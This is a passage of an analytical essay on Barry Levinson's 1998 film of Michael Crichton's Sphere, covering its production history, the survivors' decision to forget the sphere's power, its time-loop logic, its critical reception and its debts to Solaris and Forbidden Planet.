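Crichton declined to write the film of *Sphere*. He compared rewriting his own stories to "having the baby too many times", according to Qwipster's *Sphere (1998)* (1998), a detailed production history that gives no sources. He instead became one of the producers and offered notes, so the film's last scene, in which the survivors say why they are giving up the power, is mostly other people's work.

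Barry Levinson, who had already filmed Crichton's *Disclosure*, directed the 1998 version. Dustin Hoffman plays Norman, Sharon Stone plays Beth and Samuel L. Jackson plays Harry. Stephen Hauser and Paul Attanasio wrote the script from an earlier adaptation by Kurt Wimmer, which Levinson thought focused too much on the technology and strayed too far from the book.

In late 1996, Warner Bros. halted preparations because it was worried about the cost of filming in water. Qwipster reports that the studio wanted to cut $10 million from an $85 million budget and 20 days from a 90-day shoot, and to rework the script accordingly. Levinson and Hoffman made the political satire *Wag the Dog* during the break. Shooting on *Sphere* began on March 17, 1997, according to the film database TCM.

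Levinson shows the giant squid only as a shape on a sonar screen. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film assumes that he was saving money. Qwipster adds that Levinson had watched other films with giant squid, thought the creatures all looked fake, and decided that leaving his to viewers' imagination would be scarier. The choice suits the story, in which the squid comes from a character's imagination.

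### "We weren't ready"

The film's survivors also sit in a decompression chamber and agree to forget, but their stated reason is different, that people aren't ready for the power. The Pop Culturists' *Thoughts on Sphere* (2022), a blog post, transcribes much of the scene. Norman calls the power "the greatest gift in the history of mankind" and says people are so primitive that what they "manifested" was "the worst in us". Another survivor answers, "We weren't ready, Norman." Norman talks about imagination and what people are capable of, then agrees that "we're not ready."

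The transcription may not be perfect. Looper's *The Ending Of Sphere Explained* gives a slightly different version of Norman's speech, which mentions the fears people carry with them but includes the same remark about being primitive.

This states the maturity reading explicitly. In the novel, Norman says something similar, but earlier, and he blames only a lack of practice. The filmmakers moved the idea to the farewell scene and made it the reason for the decision. They also made it gloomier, because being primitive is harder to fix than a lack of practice. "We weren't ready" could refer only to the three people in the chamber, but the nearby words "mankind" and "primitive" make that reading unlikely.

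In his speech, the film's Norman also says that people have a best and a worst inside them, and that the power brought out the worst. This contradicts the novel, where the presence in the sphere objects to dividing people in two this way. The difference matters to the imagination reading. Norman also describes the power as an offer to have whatever you imagine, which makes it sound like a wish.

It isn't clear who came up with the line about not being ready. Hoffman compared the book with the script and made over 80 pages of notes on what he might use, and IMDb reports that the actors improvised many scenes. Norman's stammering in the chamber would be consistent with improvisation. The line is therefore weak evidence of what Crichton meant in 1987, though he may have shared the idea. Qwipster says he believed that contact with aliens would bring out people's worst traits and that even leading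 scientists would be unprepared. That is closer to the film than anything he told the *Los Angeles Times*.

Norman apologises to Beth for doing something "very, very inappropriate" to her. In the film they had an affair while she was his patient, and she attempted suicide after he ended it. According to Qwipster, Hoffman and Stone came up with the idea that the characters had been doctor and patient. After the apology, the survivors hold hands, agree to forget "the sphere, the power, all that ever was", and count to three. Norman and Beth will presumably remember the affair, since it happened years before the dive, but they may well forget the apology.

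### What happens to Norman

In the novel, Norman enters the sphere last, knowing what it does, and has a long conversation with a presence inside. In the film he enters early, without knowing it, and has no such conversation. The sphere's surface reflects everything in the room except the people. According to the plot summary by RetroZap, a site that reviews old science-fiction films, Harry sees his reflection appear on the surface and vanishes. When Norman comes looking for him, Harry reappears at his feet, and Norman notices that he now has a reflection too. Qwipster explains that the surface shows people only when they are inside.

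In the film, Beth is right when she accuses Norman of having been in the sphere, whereas in the novel she is wrong. He also contributed to the deaths. RetroZap traces the jellyfish that kill Fletcher, one of the Navy crew, to a childhood accident in which Norman jumped off a boat into a school of them. All three survivors have used the power without knowing they had it.

In the novel, the psychologist knows what the sphere does and blunders anyway, which is one of the better arguments for the maturity reading. The film loses that argument because nobody in it enters the sphere knowing what it does. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the team needed more information rather than more moral maturity.

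The film partly makes up for this by adding another group of victims. The team finds a mummified astronaut in the cockpit, and the survivors work out that the ship's crew also went into the sphere and then killed each other. This gives the film a larger sample of humanity than the novel, although the astronauts were also shut in together, far from help.

In the novel, Beth places the explosives deliberately and Norman arms them, whereas in the film her thoughts about wanting to die start the detonators. The film's version is a much clearer example of someone failing to control a thought, because clumsiness plays no part. But a person with suicidal thoughts is ill, which is different from being immature, and the film's Beth has a history that the novel's Beth doesn't.

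The three reach the submarine, but their combined fear produces a shared illusion that they are back inside the spacecraft. Norman realises that they are still in the submarine and launches it in time to escape the blast. In Looper's interpretation, Norman can see through the illusion only because he has broken away from the darker parts of his mind.

The film's ending treats people as too primitive for the power, even though Norman has just managed, under extreme pressure, to stop believing in something frightening, which is most of what the survivors would need to learn. He does this only once, however, and his training as a psychologist may have helped. It is also easier to dismiss an illusion than a real squid that is breaking the walls. If the squid was real and the spacecraft was not, Norman has done only the easier of the two, but the film never settles which of its horrors are real,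 as RetroZap complains.

In the film's neatest new detail, Harry's mind fills the habitat with copies of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* that are blank after page 87, because he never read any further as a child. Like the novel's shrimp without stomachs, the books lack what their creator didn't know, but no zoologist has to explain why.

### The unknown event

In the film, Harry bases his prediction that everyone will die on the ship's log rather than, as in the novel, on the builders' ignorance. The log records the encounter with the black hole as an "unknown entry event". Harry argues that if the team gets home, they will tell people how time travel works and what its dangers are, so a computer built fifty years later should recognise it. The computer doesn't, so he concludes, "just as a matter of deductive logic", that they never got home.

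The film's logic is worse than the novel's, because a ship's computer might not recognise something that physicists on Earth understood, and the Navy might keep the discovery secret. But the phrase is easy to remember, and it gives the survivors a second reason to forget. In RetroZap's account, they agree to forget because the future has no knowledge of what happened to them. In the novel, readers have to make most of that connection themselves.

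Duke (2012), in *Retro Nostalgia*, a column on older science fiction, admires the way the ending fulfils its own prophecy but sees a drawback. Because the ship comes from the future, the mistakes that taught the survivors their lesson must always happen, and humanity never learns it. The novel has this problem too, but it is more painful in the film because Norman, Beth and Harry know that the sphere will kill a crew of astronauts who have probably not been born yet, and they choose not to leave a note.

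One of the bodies was already in the cockpit, so a note might have been useless. But in that case the forgetting was going to happen anyway, which makes it harder to admire as a wise decision. The SF Encyclopedia accepts that the ending doesn't quite contradict the paradox, but says that agreeing to forget everything "pretty much obviates its plot".

### Where the sphere goes

In the novel, the explosion destroys the place where the sphere lay. In the film, the sphere survives the explosion, rises out of the ocean and flies off into space.

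The sphere's launch was probably a late addition. Qwipster says that test screenings went very badly and led to reshoots, and that the original ending had no launch. TCM lists additional photography in mid-January 1998, a month before the film opened. IMDb describes a television version that follows the shooting script. In it, a helicopter arrives, officials interview the three survivors separately, and none of them seems to know that anything went wrong. The camera then moves down to the sea, where the sphere presumably still is.

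The television ending makes the survivors look reckless, because anyone with a submarine could find the sphere, and the only people who know what it does have made themselves forget. The sphere's launch fixes this serious weakness in forgetting as a plan by removing the danger that someone else will soon gain the same power.

Sources disagree about who launches the sphere. In RetroZap's account, it launches itself, which makes its departure look like a judgment that the characters aren't mature enough for its power. In The Pop Culturists' account, Norman, Beth and Harry send it away, and Qwipster also attributes the launch to their pact. If that is right, three frightened people have deliberately used the power together to do something difficult without hurting anyone, which suggests they became ready for it at about the time they agreed they weren't.

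The launch does not remove the power the survivors already have. Looper points out that forgetting a power is not the same as losing it, and that Norman had it for most of the film without remembering how he got it. In the novel, the survivors mean to remove both the power and the memory. The film's wording could mean that they lose both, or only the memory. If they lose only the memory, all three go home still able to kill someone with a bad dream, and they would not know why the deaths were happening.

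RetroZap's summary of the film includes no equivalent of the novel's hint that Beth secretly keeps the power. The hint would have been hard to film because it depends on a change in her looks. Sharon Stone played Beth from the beginning, so Norman's compliment would not have suggested to the audience that she had become more beautiful.

Qwipster suggests that the sphere may be flying home, or to wherever the spaceship will one day find it. The second would only postpone the problem, since the crew would bring the sphere aboard and die. It would also mean that nobody ever made the sphere, because the ship would carry it into the past, the survivors would release it, and it would wait in space for the same ship.

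### What critics made of it

Warner Bros. released the film on February 13, 1998. It earned $73.4 million worldwide, about half of it in the United States and Canada, against a budget of $73 to $80 million. Cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales, so the studio lost money. On Rotten Tomatoes, 12% of 57 reviews are positive, and the audience score is 38%. Its Metacritic score is 35 out of 100, based on 21 critics. Audiences polled by CinemaScore gave it a poor grade of C−.

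Several critics disliked the ending in particular. Roger Ebert thought the film's best idea was the old question of whether humans are mature enough for the secrets of the universe, but that a puny special-effects shot spoiled the mood of the last scenes. He probably meant the launch, which The Pop Culturists found unintentionally funny coming straight after a poignant scene. Jonathan Rosenbaum (1998) wrote that the "cautionary ending" recalled the hokiest science-fiction films of the 1950s. Movieguide recognised the theme that people aren't ready for such power but didn't think it was enough to make anyone care.

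In the Los Angeles Times' *20,000 Leitmotifs Under the Sea*, Kenneth Turan found the film "more inventive at posing than at answering" its questions, and more ordinary the more it explained itself. Years later, Inverse disagreed with a similar complaint from Ebert, arguing that the book has much the same plot and people generally liked it. Inverse has a point, and the film explains the sphere no more than the book does. But the film does explain the moral, and Norman's speech leaves the audience little to work out.

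### *Solaris* and *Forbidden Planet*

Ebert called *Sphere* a watered-down version of *Solaris*, and Rosenbaum compared it with both *Solaris* and *Forbidden Planet*. In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), which Andrei Tarkovsky later filmed, a planet uses a psychologist's memories to create a living copy of his dead wife. Ebert explains in his essay on Tarkovsky's film that the copy has free will and knows that the woman she is based on is dead.

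In *Forbidden Planet* (1956), a scientist uses a machine left behind by an extinct alien race, and it turns his unconscious anger into an invisible monster that kills people. The same machine had destroyed the aliens who built it, because they had forgotten that they still had unconscious minds.

*Solaris* treats manifestations better than *Sphere* does. Its copied wife must face what she is, whereas Jerry has moods but never has to face the fact that he is Harry. *Forbidden Planet* challenges the maturity reading more directly. Its aliens were far more advanced than humans and wise by most standards, yet they died in a single night, so it is hard to say who would be ready for such power.

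*Sphere* adds suspicion to stories like *Forbidden Planet*, because the three people with the power can't tell which of them is doing the damage. The survivors also try to get rid of the power by using it to make themselves forget it, whereas the machine in *Forbidden Planet* ends in an explosion.

In August 2020, HBO was developing a television series based on the novel, with Denise Thé, a writer on its *Westworld*, as showrunner. The series doesn't appear to have aired.
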